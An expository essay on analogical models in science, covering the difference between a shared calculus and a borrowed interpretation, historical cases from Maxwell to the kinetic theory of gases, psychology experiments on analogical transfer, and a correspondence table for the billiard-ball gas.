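# Analogical models and the danger of transferring an interpretation along with a calculus

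## What is borrowed from a familiar system: a calculus and an interpretation

An analogical model is a familiar system used to reason about a less familiar one. Physicists have treated a gas as a box of billiard balls and an atom as a tiny solar system, and economists have studied a national economy by running water through tanks and pipes. The practice is old and often very productive. Someone who borrows a familiar system usually takes two things from it: a set of formulas with rules for working out their consequences, and a picture of what the formulas are about. This is risky because the picture can be wrong for the new system even when the formulas are right.

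### The closed watch

René Descartes described the underlying problem in a classic passage of *Principles of Philosophy* (1644). One craftsman, he wrote, can make two clocks that look alike from the outside and keep equally good time but have quite different wheels inside. He was thinking of his own physics, which explained visible things by the motions of particles too small to see, and he granted that God might have produced the same appearances in some other way.

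The motion of a clock's hands doesn't reveal which gears drive them. The hour hand turns once for every 12 turns of the minute hand. A clockmaker can get that ratio with two pairs of gears, one that slows the motion by a factor of 3 and another by a factor of 4, or with pairs that slow it by factors of 2 and 6. Someone watching the dial can learn that the product is 12 but not which factors produce it, however long they watch. More generally, two mechanisms that always produce the same dial readings can't be told apart by watching the dial.

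Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld took up the image in *The Evolution of Physics* (1938), comparing the physicist to a man with a watch he cannot open. He sees the hands move and hears the ticking. If he is ingenious, he may think of a mechanism that would explain everything he observes, but he can never be sure that no other mechanism would. Einstein and Infeld went further than Descartes by adding that the man cannot compare his picture with the real mechanism, or even imagine what such a comparison would mean.

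That last step is too strong for many systems. Physicists now make images of single atoms, and anyone who has the file can read every number in a neural network. But the man with the watch still has to get his picture of the mechanism from somewhere, and if he guesses that it contains gears, he has probably seen gears in a mill or another clock.

### One formula, two readings

A *calculus*, in the sense that matters here, is a set of symbols with rules for deriving some formulas from others, taken apart from what the symbols stand for. (The differential calculus is one example among very many.) An *interpretation* is an assignment of things, properties and relations to those symbols. Take this formula:

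x = k × (the change in y per second)

Suppose k is 2, x stays at 6, and y starts at 0. Then y grows by 3 every second and reaches 12 after four seconds. You can work this out without knowing what the letters mean.

Now let x be a force in newtons, k a mass in kilograms and y a speed in metres per second. The formula is then a law of mechanics, and a frictionless cart of 2 kilograms, under a steady push of 6 newtons, moves at 12 metres per second after four seconds. Or let x be an electric current in amperes, k the capacitance of a capacitor (a device that stores electric charge) in farads, and y the voltage across it. A capacitor of 2 farads that receives 6 amperes reaches 12 volts after four seconds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* describes this pairing of voltage with velocity. Before digital computers, engineers built simple circuits of this kind to study mechanical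 systems.

The engineer in that case understands the circuit and wants to know about the cart. The circuit is the *source*, the familiar system being borrowed, and the cart is the *target*, the system it is meant to help explain. These roles depend on what a person already understands, so a student who understands carts but not capacitors would use the cart as the source. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, there is a formal analogy between the cart and the capacitor because both are interpretations of the same calculus, as are a swinging pendulum and an oscillating circuit.

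Adding up y over the four seconds correctly gives 24 for both systems. For the cart, this is a distance of 24 metres, but for the capacitor it is 24 volt-seconds, which is not a distance. Someone who concluded that the capacitor had travelled 24 metres would have made no error in the calculus, but would have carried over an interpretation that is false of capacitors. The mistake is obvious with a capacitor on the bench, but the same kind of mistake can pass for a result when nobody can look inside the target.

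### Two senses of "model"

The word "model" has at least two meanings in this literature. Frigg calls them logical models and representational models in *Models and Theories* (2023).

A logical model is whatever makes a formal sentence true once somebody has interpreted its symbols. Frigg's example is "Fa & Ga", which means "object a has property F, and object a has property G". If a is the Tower of London, F is the property of having been founded in 1066, and G is the property of being the place where Lady Jane Grey was executed, then the sentence is true, and the Tower with those two properties is a logical model of it. Immanuel Kant is another, with the properties of being born in Königsberg and of having written the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Under a suitable interpretation, anything can be a logical model.

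A representational model stands for something else. A miniature ocean liner in a travel agent's window stands for the ship, whether or not anyone has a formula that the miniature satisfies. The Tower, by contrast, satisfies "Fa & Ga" without standing for anything.

Suppes (1960), in *A Comparison of the Meaning and Uses of Models in Mathematics and the Empirical Sciences*, compared a physicist's account of the atom with the logician Alfred Tarski's definition of a model as a realization that satisfies all the valid sentences of a theory. He argued that the concept is the same in both fields and only its use differs. He may well be right about the concept, but Frigg's distinction is more useful to someone borrowing a model, because a thing can succeed in one role and fail in the other.

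To explain planetary motion, Newton imagined two perfect spheres, a very heavy one at rest and a light one moving round it, with no force between them except gravity and nothing else in the universe. In Frigg's account, the spheres are a logical model of the equation "force equals mass times acceleration", because the equation is true of them, and Newton could derive from it that the lighter sphere moves in an ellipse. The spheres also represent the sun and a planet. Real planets pull on one another, so their paths depart slightly from ellipses. The spheres therefore represent the solar system imperfectly, but the equation remains exactly true of them.

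Scientists also often use the word "model" for the equations themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers long resisted this usage because equations looked to them like axioms, and a model is something that satisfies axioms. In this report, a bare set of equations is a calculus.

### Braithwaite's account and the two dangers

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite worked out the relation between calculus and model most fully, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953) and later papers. In his view, a scientific theory consists of a calculus and a set of rules that connect some of the calculus's symbols with observable things. In the theory of gases, the usual example, no instrument measures the momentum of a single particle. But Barbour explains in *Models in Science* that a rule can identify the pressure of the gas, which a gauge does measure, with the change of momentum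 in all the particles that hit the wall.

To get a model in Braithwaite's sense, one removes a theory's interpretation and gives its symbols a new one. Frigg quotes him describing a model as a "second interpretation of the calculus" (1954) and "another interpretation of the theory's calculus" (1962). For example, symbols that refer to molecules and their paths in the theory refer to billiard balls and their paths in the model. The new interpretation has to be in familiar terms, a condition that Frigg traces to the philosopher Mary Hesse among others. Without this condition, almost any new interpretation would count as a model, and most of these models would not be useful.

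Braithwaite also had an explanation of why a familiar reading helps. In the theory, the symbols at the top of the deductions, the ones for unobservable things, get whatever meaning they have from the observable consequences at the bottom. In the model the order is reversed. Everybody knows from the outset what a ball is and what a collision is, and the consequences follow from things already understood. (Whether a finished theory still needs its model is a separate dispute.)

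Critics thought this account counted far too many things as models. Frigg reports Marshall Spector's objection that the theory of sound and the theory of electric circuits share a formal structure, so on Braithwaite's definition each is a model of the other, though they have no subject in common. Defenders of the definition accepted that consequence. Spector and Peter Achinstein also argued that models in science don't just satisfy the same formulas but bear some real relation to a part of the world, such as a physical similarity. Frigg replies that this begs the question unless the critics can say why a model has to represent anything.

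The dispute over the word need not be settled. In practice, a physicist who uses billiard balls to think about a gas is treating them as a representation of the gas, whatever the official definition. Braithwaite knew this and called it "as if" thinking. A physicist may think of a hydrogen atom as if it were a small solar system, provided she remembers that it isn't one. This is why he wrote, in his best-known remark on the subject, quoted by Frigg, that "the price of the employment of models is eternal vigilance."

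*Scientific Explanation* warns of two dangers in using models. One is identifying the theory with its model, so that the things the theory is about are taken to be the things in the model. Hardly anyone, as Frigg observes, literally believes that a gas is a collection of billiard balls. But people do make the subtler mistake of attributing to the gas some property of the balls that nothing in the theory justifies.

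Braithwaite's other danger, which people mention much less, concerns logical necessity. A formula that is necessarily true of the source may be only contingently true of the target, or not true of it at all. Someone who has the source in mind may then suppose that the target *must* obey the formula. One example is the rule that the amount in a and b together equals the amount in a plus the amount in b. If "amount" means the number of marbles, arithmetic guarantees that two bags of 50 make 100. If it means mass, the rule still holds, but chemists had to find out by weighing that 50 grams of water and 50 grams of alcohol make 100 grams. If it means volume, the rule fails, because 50 millilitres of water and 50 of alcohol make only about 96 or 97 millilitres. Thinking about marbles could not have shown that the rule holds for mass but fails for volume.

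In Frigg's version of the resulting rule, only properties that the source has by virtue of satisfying the calculus may be carried across. The numbers painted on billiard balls, which molecules lack, play no part in any formula about collisions, so every derivation would still hold without them. Mass is different, because momentum can't be calculated without it.

A property can pass this rule and still be false of the target. Frigg's example of a permitted inference is that a molecule, like a ball, bounces off the wall of its container at the angle at which it arrived. This follows from the formulas for perfectly elastic balls and a smooth wall. On most real surfaces, however, molecules tend to leave in directions that have little to do with how they arrived, as the Danish physicist Martin Knudsen found early in the twentieth century. The rule only tests whether the calculus supports a claim,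 and experiments are needed to find out whether, and in which respects, the target satisfies that calculus.

It is not always obvious whether a property belongs to the calculus or only to its original interpretation. Barbour's example is light. Physicists who knew that sound was a wave used the analogy to develop a very successful wave theory of light. They also concluded that light, like sound, must travel through a medium, which they called the ether. Sound does need air or some other material. But the formulas for a wave contain only a quantity that varies from place to place and a speed at which the variation travels, and their derivations do not assume that the quantity is the movement of a material. With hindsight, the ether looks as irrelevant to the calculus as the paint on a billiard ball. Many nineteenth-century physicists thought it nearly a point of logic that a wave must be a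 wave *in* something, so the case arguably illustrates both of Braithwaite's dangers.

### Neural networks

A neural network can be as hard to explain as the closed watch, even though a researcher can inspect every part of it. It is a program that turns one list of numbers into another in a series of steps called layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers, the weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing any negative result with zero. If the numbers 3 and 1 come in, the weights 2 and −4 give 2, while the weights −1 and 1 give −2, which the rule turns into 0. The results, here 2 and 0, are the layer's *activations* for that input. Words and other symbols have to become numbers first, so the network stores a list of numbers for each of them, its *embedding*. The weights usually start out random, and *training* adjusts them by comparing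 the network's output with the desired output on a great many examples and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. (Engineers also call the finished network "a model", a usage unrelated to the senses above.) A researcher with access to the trained network can print every weight and activation and repeat any step of the arithmetic. But the printout may run to billions of numbers, and it doesn't show what an activation such as the 2 above stands for, or whether it stands for anything. Training favours weights that produce the right outputs, however they do it, and two networks that start from different random weights can end up giving the same answers with different numbers inside. To explain how such a network gets its answers, a researcher needs a much shorter description in terms that mean something to people, and often takes that description from a system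 she already understands.

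## Deciding whether to borrow a model

Whether to use a familiar system as a model depends mostly on the purpose, because a model can be good enough for calculation but worthless as an explanation.

### What the model is for

Calculation is the least demanding use of a borrowed model. The engineers who used capacitors to study carts needed only for the two systems to obey the same formula.

A model used to search for hypotheses can also contain a good deal that is false, provided somebody tests the hypotheses afterwards. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot compared a heat engine to a waterfall, a comparison that *The shift from metaphor to analogy in Western science* (Gentner and Jeziorski, 1993) analyses in detail. The power of a waterfall depends on the amount of water and the height of the drop. Carnot wrote that the power of a heat engine likewise depends on the amount of heat and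 the difference in temperature between its hot and cold ends. He knew that a waterfall's power is exactly proportional to its height, which led him to the excellent question of whether heat that "falls" from 100 to 50 °C does as much work as heat that falls from 50 to 0 °C. It doesn't, although the same amount of water would do equal work over two equal drops. By the modern formula, an ideal engine that takes in 100 joules of heat can deliver 13.4 joules of work between 100 and 50 °C, and 15.5 joules between 50 and 0 °C.

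A model can explain something only if its interpretation is true of the target, at least in the parts the explanation relies on. The dominant theory in Carnot's day was that heat is a weightless fluid, caloric, that can't be created or destroyed. Comparing a heat engine to a waterfall helped Carnot, but a falling fluid can't be what makes the engine run. As much water leaves the bottom of a waterfall as enters at the top, whereas a heat engine gives out less heat than it takes in because it turns some of the heat into work.

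In teaching, whether to borrow a model also depends on what the learner understands. A biology teacher may compare a cell to a restaurant kitchen, with the cooks standing for ribosomes (the structures that assemble proteins) and the dishes for proteins. Gray and Holyoak (2021), who discuss this example, stress that students have to understand why the source behaves as it does before they can transfer anything from it. They also point out that kitchens, unlike cells, do not reproduce by splitting in two.

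The most demanding use of a borrowed model is as evidence that the target probably has a property because the source has it. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, says scientists rely on such arguments when a hypothesis is too new to have other support, and in fields such as archaeology that often lack direct tests. He also sets out three requirements that Mary Hesse proposed in 1966: some of the similarities must be observable, the relations within each system must be causal, and the target must not lack anything essential. Her example is an argument that there are people on the Moon, since it is a sphere like the Earth. The argument fails because the Moon has no atmosphere. Even an argument that meets all three requirements only makes its conclusion plausible. Gentner and Jeziorski treat the inferences from an analogy as conjectures to be checked separately.

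### Maxwell's imaginary fluid

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell showed in 1855–56 how to borrow a model without believing in it. Electrical science at the time was a collection of partial theories, and no one had satisfactorily connected static electricity with electric currents. In *On Faraday's Lines of Force*, Maxwell saw a drawback in both of the usual ways to simplify such a subject. A physicist who works with bare formulas loses sight of the phenomena, while one who adopts a physical hypothesis sees the facts only through it and may be "carried beyond the truth by a favourite hypothesis".

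Maxwell instead used what he called a physical analogy, a "partial similarity between the laws of one science and those of another". He took an example from William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. If we take a problem about attraction by an inverse-square force and replace "centre of attraction" with "source of heat", the attraction at a point with "flow of heat", and "potential" (the quantity whose steepness gives the force) with "temperature", we get a correct problem about heat conduction with the same solution. But physicists believed that heat passes between neighbouring parts of a body while attraction acts across a distance, a difference nobody could discover from the formulas.

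For electricity, Maxwell started from Michael Faraday's picture of electric and magnetic action as lines running through space. A line of force shows the direction of the force at each point but not its strength. Maxwell therefore widened the lines into tubes and imagined an incompressible fluid moving through them. The fluid speeds up where a tube narrows, so its speed can represent the strength of the force.

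This works for electric charges because fluid flowing out from a source slows with distance in the same way that electric force weakens. Suppose a source gives out a fixed volume of fluid every second, equally in all directions. Since the fluid can't be compressed, the same volume has to cross every sphere around the source each second. The area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius, so the fluid moves at a quarter of the speed at twice the distance and a ninth of the speed at three times the distance.

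Maxwell also supposed that the fluid moves through a resisting medium, so that its pressure drops along the way. This made the calculations simpler, because pressures from different sources add up. If a source produces a pressure of 12 units at 1 metre, it produces 6 at 2 metres and 4 at 3 metres. A point 2 metres from one such source and 3 metres from another therefore has a pressure of 10. The force in any direction is proportional to how steeply the total pressure falls in that direction.

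Tripodi and Ruta (2024), in *Maxwell's Early Unitary View of Electricity and Fluid Mechanics*, collect the passages in which Maxwell extended the fluid picture. He represented an insulating material that transmits electric action more easily as a medium with less resistance, a tiny magnet as a cell that fluid enters by one face and leaves by the opposite one, and a steady current as fluid driven round a circuit against resistance. In the current's case, the pressure corresponded to what electricians called tension. Maxwell noted that this tension was physically the same as the potential in problems about charges at rest, which was the kind of connection he was looking for.

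Maxwell called the fluid imaginary and denied that he was proposing a physical theory of "a science in which I have hardly made a single experiment". Wilhelm Weber already had a serious physical theory, in which he derived electrical effects from forces between moving particles, and Maxwell granted that it met the requirements perhaps better than any other. He objected to it, mainly because its forces depended on the particles' velocities, but he also thought it useful to have two ways of looking at a subject. He wrote that the chief merit of a temporary theory is to guide experiment "without impeding the progress of the true theory when it appears".

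Maxwell noted that light bends on entering glass exactly as a particle would if strong forces acted on it at the surface. This analogy holds for the light's direction but not its speed. Physicists had still long taken it for the true explanation of refraction. He thought they could safely keep using it as an artificial method for certain problems.

### Whether a finished theory needs its model

Maxwell also thought a model could be worth keeping after it had supplied the mathematics. He wrote that one could remove the vibrating medium from the wave theory of light and keep only the mathematics of something that alternates. The result might rest strictly on observation, but he thought it would probably be less vivid and less fertile. Later physicists and philosophers disagreed about how much that loss matters.

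The French physicist Pierre Duhem saw little use for models in physics. He held that a theory should classify experimental laws by deriving them from a few principles. He considered model-building an English habit that served only "the pleasure of the imagination" and led people to confuse the model with the theory. Ariew and Barker (1986), in *Duhem on Maxwell*, report that he used Maxwell as his example. In 1855–56 Maxwell had proposed only to illustrate, but in 1861–62 he offered a mechanical model to "represent or to explain" electric and magnetic actions. Ariew and Barker agree that Maxwell came to regard such fluid motions, usually some form of vortex, as possible candidates for reality. On that reading, he moved some way towards the attitude he had warned against.

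Duhem wanted to do without the source but keep both the calculus and its interpretation in the target. When the German physicist Heinrich Hertz said that the essential thing in Maxwell's theories was Maxwell's equations, Duhem answered that "a physicist is not an algebraist". A physicist learns nothing from an equation until rules connect its letters with measurable quantities.

The best answer to Duhem is what came out of Maxwell's boldness. The later work introduced a new quantity, the displacement current, which Duhem called an incredible rashness because no well-established experiment required it. With that quantity in the equations, Maxwell could predict electromagnetic waves, and Hertz produced them in the late 1880s. Duhem sent his study of Maxwell to Pierre Curie, who replied, in Duhem's own words, that French physicists would do well to show some of that incredible rashness. (Historians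 still dispute how much of the discovery Maxwell owed to the analogy, as Bartha notes.)

Rudolf Carnap, Carl Hempel and Mario Bunge made a narrower claim than Duhem. Carnap argued in *Foundations of Logic and Mathematics* (1939) that a model has aesthetic or teaching value, or at best helps with discovery, and that a physicist can apply the theory without it. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), allowed that analogies help people find and grasp explanations, but held that a systematic statement of an explanation can leave them out. Bunge saw analogies as a sign that a theory was still growing. Mature electrodynamics, in his example, uses the electromagnetic field and no longer needs elastic tubes.

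The English physicist Norman Campbell had argued the opposite in *Physics: The Elements* (1920), using a deliberately silly theory. In it, a and b are constants, and c and d are two quantities that are always equal. The electrical resistance of a piece of pure metal is a(c² + d²), and its absolute temperature is cd/b. Because c equals d, the resistance is 2ac² and the temperature is c²/b, so the resistance divided by the temperature is 2ab, a constant. The theory therefore implies that resistance is proportional to absolute temperature, which is roughly true of many pure metals.

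Nobody would accept this as an explanation, although the derivation is valid and the conclusion is more or less correct. Campbell thought it lacked an analogy. In the theory of gases, by contrast, the unobservable quantities belong to moving particles, and people know how moving particles behave. Rothbart (2008), in *Scientific Prototypes as Analogies of Nature*, sums up Campbell's position as the view that models make up a theory's content, so anyone who believes the theory is committed to them.

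A defender of Hempel can reply that the silly theory has another fault. Campbell constructed it to yield one law that he already knew, and it yields no others. If the same c and d also led to ten unexpected laws that experiments confirmed, physicists would probably take c and d seriously without any picture of them. Quantum mechanics is arguably in that position. Rothbart, who is sympathetic to models, concedes that nobody needs to be able to visualise them.

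Hesse's argument in *Models and Analogies in Science* concerns prediction, and it seems stronger than Campbell's. Suppose a physicist has a formula for waves, with one symbol for amplitude and another for frequency, and knows that amplitude corresponds to the brightness of light. Nothing in the formula connects frequency with colour. But a physicist who thinks of sound knows that frequency corresponds to pitch, and would naturally try colour as the counterpart of pitch. Hesse argued that without a model, a theory gives no guidance about what its symbols might mean in a new domain, and so makes no predictions there. She thought research should next investigate the features of the source that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target.

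A defender of formal theories can cite Paul Dirac's work on the electron as evidence that mathematics sometimes gives this guidance by itself, although Dirac also drew on an analogy. His 1928 equation for the electron, which was consistent with relativity, had unwanted solutions with negative energy. No mechanical picture had produced these solutions, but Dirac needed an interpretation to get a prediction from them. He took it partly from atoms, where an electron missing from an inner shell leaves a gap. He pictured space as full of negative-energy electrons and treated a gap among them as a particle. At first he took this particle for a proton, but in 1931 he predicted a positively charged particle with the same mass as the electron, which Carl Anderson detected the following year.

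Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the purposes a model might serve. Carnap, Hempel and Bunge are right about stating a completed theory and calculating with it, since its symbols already have their own meanings. Hesse is right about the search for hypotheses, except that mathematics can sometimes take the model's place. Campbell's claim, about explanation, is the hardest to judge. His example shows that a valid derivation isn't enough to explain a law, but it doesn't show that a familiar picture is what was missing. Duhem's charge that people confuse models with theories is partly psychological, and psychologists have since done relevant experiments.

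### What borrowing does to the people who reason with it

The best-known experiments use a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so they meet at the tumour. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave people a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads, so he splits his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time.

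Most people could use the story when prompted. In an experiment where the instructions suggested using it, 76% of the 47 people who had read it proposed converging rays, compared with 8% of 50 people who had read no story. Gick and Holyoak then had people memorise the story along with two irrelevant ones, as if for a memory test. When told that one of the stories might help, 11 out of 12 people found the solution. Without that hint, only 3 out of 15 did, and two of the three said they hadn't thought of using the stories. When people memorised only the relevant story, 43% solved the problem unprompted, and a hint brought the total to 76%.

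The numbers are small, but the general pattern has held up. Pedone and colleagues (2001), summarising this work and its 1983 sequel, reported that about 10% of people succeeded without a story and about 30% with one, and that another 50% succeeded after a hint. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, reviewed later research and similarly concluded that people usually apply an earlier case well once something reminds them of it, but often fail to recall it in a new context.

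Some conditions can make people more likely to use a helpful analogy. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) found that people who compared two stories often worked out the general idea for themselves, and the better they stated it, the more often they solved the new problem. Having people summarise a single story, or adding a statement of its principle or a diagram, helped little. Timing may matter too. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people used helpful analogies without prompting when they came across them after failing to solve a problem, but in a similar condition Gick and Holyoak had seen no advantage from trying the problem before reading the story.

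People who borrow a solution also seem to think of fewer others. In the experiment with 76% success, people who had read about the general made 1.17 other proposals on average, compared with 2.12 for people without a story. Only 2% of them suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% of those without a story. This may be partly because people stop looking once they have a good answer. But one participant in an earlier experiment remarked, "I like my first solution so much", and said he found it hard to think of any more.

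People also carried over a bad idea. In another experiment, 45 students had to solve the general's problem themselves, and 24 of them suggested sending small groups one after another down the same road. Ten of these 24 later suggested spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. That can't work in the puzzle as stated, because the healthy tissue in the path receives the same rays as the tumour. We don't know how many of the students thought it would work, because the instructions asked for every idea, even ones they would reject.

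Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, asked whether different sources lead to different mistakes about the same target, the simple electric circuit. A 6-volt battery drives 2 amperes through a 3-ohm resistor. Adding an identical resistor in series cuts the current to 1 ampere, and adding an identical battery in series instead raises it to 4, as one would guess. Parallel connections are less intuitive. Two batteries in parallel still drive 2 amperes through one resistor, while two resistors in parallel let 4 amperes flow from one battery.

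People who picture electric current as water should find batteries easier than resistors. Stacking one tank on another doubles the height of the water and so doubles the pressure, but placing them side by side does not. Resistors should be harder because a narrow pipe seems like an obstacle, and two obstacles seem worse than one, even side by side. People who picture a crowd moving through gates should do better with resistors, because two gates side by side obviously let more people through. They should do worse with batteries, because a crowd has no good counterpart of a battery.

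In Gentner and Gentner's first experiment, 36 students with little knowledge of physics answered questions about such circuits and then reported how they had pictured electricity. The results fit the predicted pattern, but the analysis included only 15 of the 36 students: seven who had consistently thought of water and understood how it behaves, and eight who had consistently thought of moving objects. Gentner and Gentner call the difference significant at the 5% level, but the F value they give, 4.53 with 1 and 13 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a probability of about 5.3%, so the evidence is a little weaker than they state.

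In the second experiment, 18 participants each learned one of three pictures of electric current: water from a tank, water from a pump, or mice running through gates. On one set of questions, 93% of answers in the mouse group put the current with two side-by-side resistors at or above the current with one, compared with 63% in the water groups. This scoring was lenient, because it accepted "equal" when the current is in fact greater. On a stricter measure, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. The prediction about batteries failed, as the tank group got 40% of the questions about the voltage of side-by-side batteries right and the mouse group got 64%.

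The reason was that people didn't understand how water flows. On questions about the flow of water in the corresponding arrangements of tanks, the tank group was right only 35% of the time. Interviews showed that even college-educated people tend to think a flow starts out strong and weakens along the pipe. They reasoned correctly by analogy from this mistaken view of water, and so made the same mistake about electric current.

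The stakes are higher in medical education, where Spiro, Coulson and colleagues found systematic misconceptions that were widespread among students. Many thought, for example, that a failing heart is weak because it has grown too large and overstretched its muscle fibres. That is roughly what happens to a single fibre stretched too far in a laboratory, but in a patient the enlargement is largely a result of the heart's weakness. *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988; published as a book chapter in 1989) proposes a remedy, which is to teach with several analogies, each chosen to correct what another gets wrong. The many small units in a muscle fibre pull, let go and pull again, much as a rowing crew does. But the units don't pull in unison as rowers do, so students need another analogy for the timing.

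One of Gentner and Gentner's interviews illustrates this remedy. A participant who pictured current as water gave the wrong answer about two resistors in parallel, then switched to picturing a crowd with two gates and quickly got it right. However, Gentner and Jeziorski warn that mixed analogies often contain contradictory correspondences and need firm rules about which source applies to which aspect of the target.

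Analogies can help learners. In *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts*, Donnelly and McDaniel compared literal explanations with analogical ones in four experiments. People answered questions about basic details better after a literal explanation, and questions that required inferences better after an analogical one.

### When borrowing is worth its cost

Before borrowing a system as a model, it makes sense to check that one can predict how it behaves in the relevant arrangement. Gentner and Gentner's participants all knew something about water, but many could not have predicted what happens when two tanks stand side by side. A few questions about tanks would have revealed the problem before anyone drew a conclusion about batteries. If the answers are poor, it may be quicker to study the target directly than to learn the source properly.

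It is probably also wise to write down some other ideas about the target before adopting the model. None of these experiments tested that precaution, but it seems unlikely to make the model harder to use. In Gick and Holyoak's study, people who worked on the tumour problem for ten minutes before reading the story used the story about as often as people who read it first.

A false interpretation does little harm if the only aim is to calculate, or if experiments on the target can quickly rule out bad hypotheses. Carnot could ask about a fall of heat without knowing what heat was, because the answer didn't depend on caloric. Borrowing is much riskier when experiments can't provide a check, which is also when people are most tempted to treat the analogy itself as evidence. Anyone who wants to use a model to explain the target should be able to name an observation that would make them give it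 up.

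## Writing out the correspondence: the billiard-ball gas

Writing down exactly what a model and its target must share makes it easier to name an observation that would refute the model. A correspondence table does this by pairing each term of the model with a term of the target and marking which pairs the derivations use. The billiard-ball gas is a good practice case because its main derivation takes six steps and later research has settled most of the doubtful entries.

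### From bouncing balls to pressure

Early in the nineteenth century John Dalton, among others, thought that a gas presses on its container because neighbouring particles repel each other. The rival idea was that the particles fly about freely and the pressure comes from their impacts on the walls. Meyer, in *Kinetic Theory of Gases* (1899), credits August Krönig and Rudolf Clausius with the founding calculation, which they made in the 1850s. Merz (1906) instead dates the modern theory from James Joule, who worked out how fast hydrogen particles must move to produce the pressure of the atmosphere.

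Put N balls, each of mass m, into a cubical box with sides of length L.

1. Take one ball, and let u be the part of its velocity that points towards the right-hand wall. When the ball bounces off that wall without losing energy, u reverses and the rest of its motion stays the same. Its momentum towards the wall changes from mu to −mu, so the wall receives 2mu.
2. Before it hits the same wall again, the ball has to cross the box and come back, a distance of 2L. This takes 2L/u seconds.
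3. The average force on the wall is the momentum it receives per second, which is 2mu divided by 2L/u, or mu²/L.
4. All N balls together exert a force of Nm(mean u²)/L.
5. Pressure is force divided by area, and the wall's area is L². The pressure p is therefore Nm(mean u²)/L³. Since L³ is the volume V, pV = Nm(mean u²).
6. The balls have no preferred direction, so the mean square of the velocity is the same along the length, breadth and height of the box. By Pythagoras's theorem the three add up to the mean squared speed, so mean u² is a third of mean v², where v is a ball's speed.

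The result is

pV = Nm(mean v²)/3

The second step ignores collisions between balls, which make little difference as long as the balls are very small. For example, when two equal balls meet head-on, they swap velocities, and each then moves toward the wall as the other would have.

Mendoza (1961), in *A sketch for a history of the kinetic theory of gases*, describes this as a very simple calculation with only one assumption, that the impacts of the molecules produce the pressure. The steps also assume that the bounces lose no energy and that the balls take up no room, don't pull on one another between collisions, and favour no direction. Anyone who remembers only the final formula will probably forget some of these assumptions.

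Measurements on real gases at moderate pressures give another formula, pV = NkT, in which T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. If both formulas hold, then m(mean v²) = 3kT. A nitrogen molecule has a mass of 4.65 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, so at 300 kelvin (27 °C) its mean squared speed is

3 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 / (4.65 × 10⁻²⁶) ≈ 267,000 m²/s²

The square root of this is about 517 metres per second. (The ordinary average speed is a little lower, about 476, because squaring gives extra weight to the fast molecules.)

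Combining the formulas also gives the temperature of the gas a counterpart, the average kinetic energy of the balls. The temperature of the balls themselves is easily mistaken for this counterpart, but heating the balls without changing their speeds would not change the pressure they exert.

### The table

Hesse sorted the properties of a source into three groups. The *positive analogy* consists of the properties the target is known to share, the *negative analogy* of those it is known not to share, and the *neutral analogy* of those it may or may not share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) traces the positive and negative groups to John Maynard Keynes, who wrote about analogy in 1921.

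The table below applies this sorting to the gas. The 1857 column reconstructs what a cautious physicist could have entered when Clausius published, assuming they accepted that a gas consists of moving molecules.

| The balls | The gas | Role in the derivation | In 1857 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Mass of a molecule | Used | Positive | Positive |
| Speed | Speed of a molecule | Used | Positive | Positive |
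| Average energy of motion | Temperature | Used to join the two formulas | Positive | Positive |
| Elastic, mirror-like bounce | A molecule's impact on the wall | Used | Neutral | True only on average |
| Diameter | Room a molecule takes up | Set to zero | Neutral | Positive |
| No pull on one another | Forces between molecules | Used: attraction set to zero | Neutral | Negative |
| Spin | Rotation of a molecule | None | Neutral | Positive for nitrogen |
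| Being tellable apart | Being tellable apart | None | Neutral | Negative for identical molecules |
| Colour | No counterpart | None | Negative | Negative |
| Warmth of each ball | No counterpart | None | Negative | Negative |

The first two columns give two interpretations of the same calculus, and the gas column should include only what the derivation needs. Maxwell took similar care when he wrote about molecules. By "particle" he meant a small part of a body, and he made no hypothesis about whether it could be divided further. For the pressure formula, a molecule can be anything that has a mass and a speed and bounces as the derivation assumes.

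The formula contains no symbol for colour or diameter, but for different reasons. Colour, like the numbers painted on the balls, plays no part in any step of the derivation. Diameter is missing because the derivation sets it to zero. With larger balls the second step fails, because a ball no longer has the full length of the box to travel in. The derivation also sets attraction to zero, by having the balls move in straight lines at constant speed. Someone who looked only at the final formula might think diameter was as irrelevant as colour.

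The opposite mistake is to think that a result depends on every premise used to derive it. The derivation of the pressure formula assumes that molecules bounce off a wall as light reflects from a mirror. Knudsen found that most real molecules don't. But if the wall is at the same temperature as the gas, molecules leave it with the same average momentum as they would after mirror-like bounces, so the formula still holds.

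People who start the table by listing the properties of billiard balls can easily leave out attraction, because billiard balls don't noticeably attract each other. The negative analogy also includes properties that the target has and the source lacks, so it helps to go through the target's known properties as well.

Neutral entries may turn out to be positive or negative. Niels Bohr's model of the atom had great early success with hydrogen, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its neutral analogies turned out to be negative when physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron. In the gas, the molecules' spin affects how much heat the gas absorbs, and whether they can be told apart affects how physicists count the gas's possible states. Their diameter and attraction affect the pressure.

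### Size and attraction

The Dutch physicist Johannes Diderik van der Waals worked out the consequences of both in his doctoral thesis of 1873.

The centres of two balls of diameter d can't be closer together than d. Each ball therefore keeps the centres of the others out of a sphere of radius d, which has eight times the ball's own volume. Because two balls share each excluded sphere, the volume lost per ball is four times the ball's own. With less room, the balls hit the walls more often and the pressure goes up.

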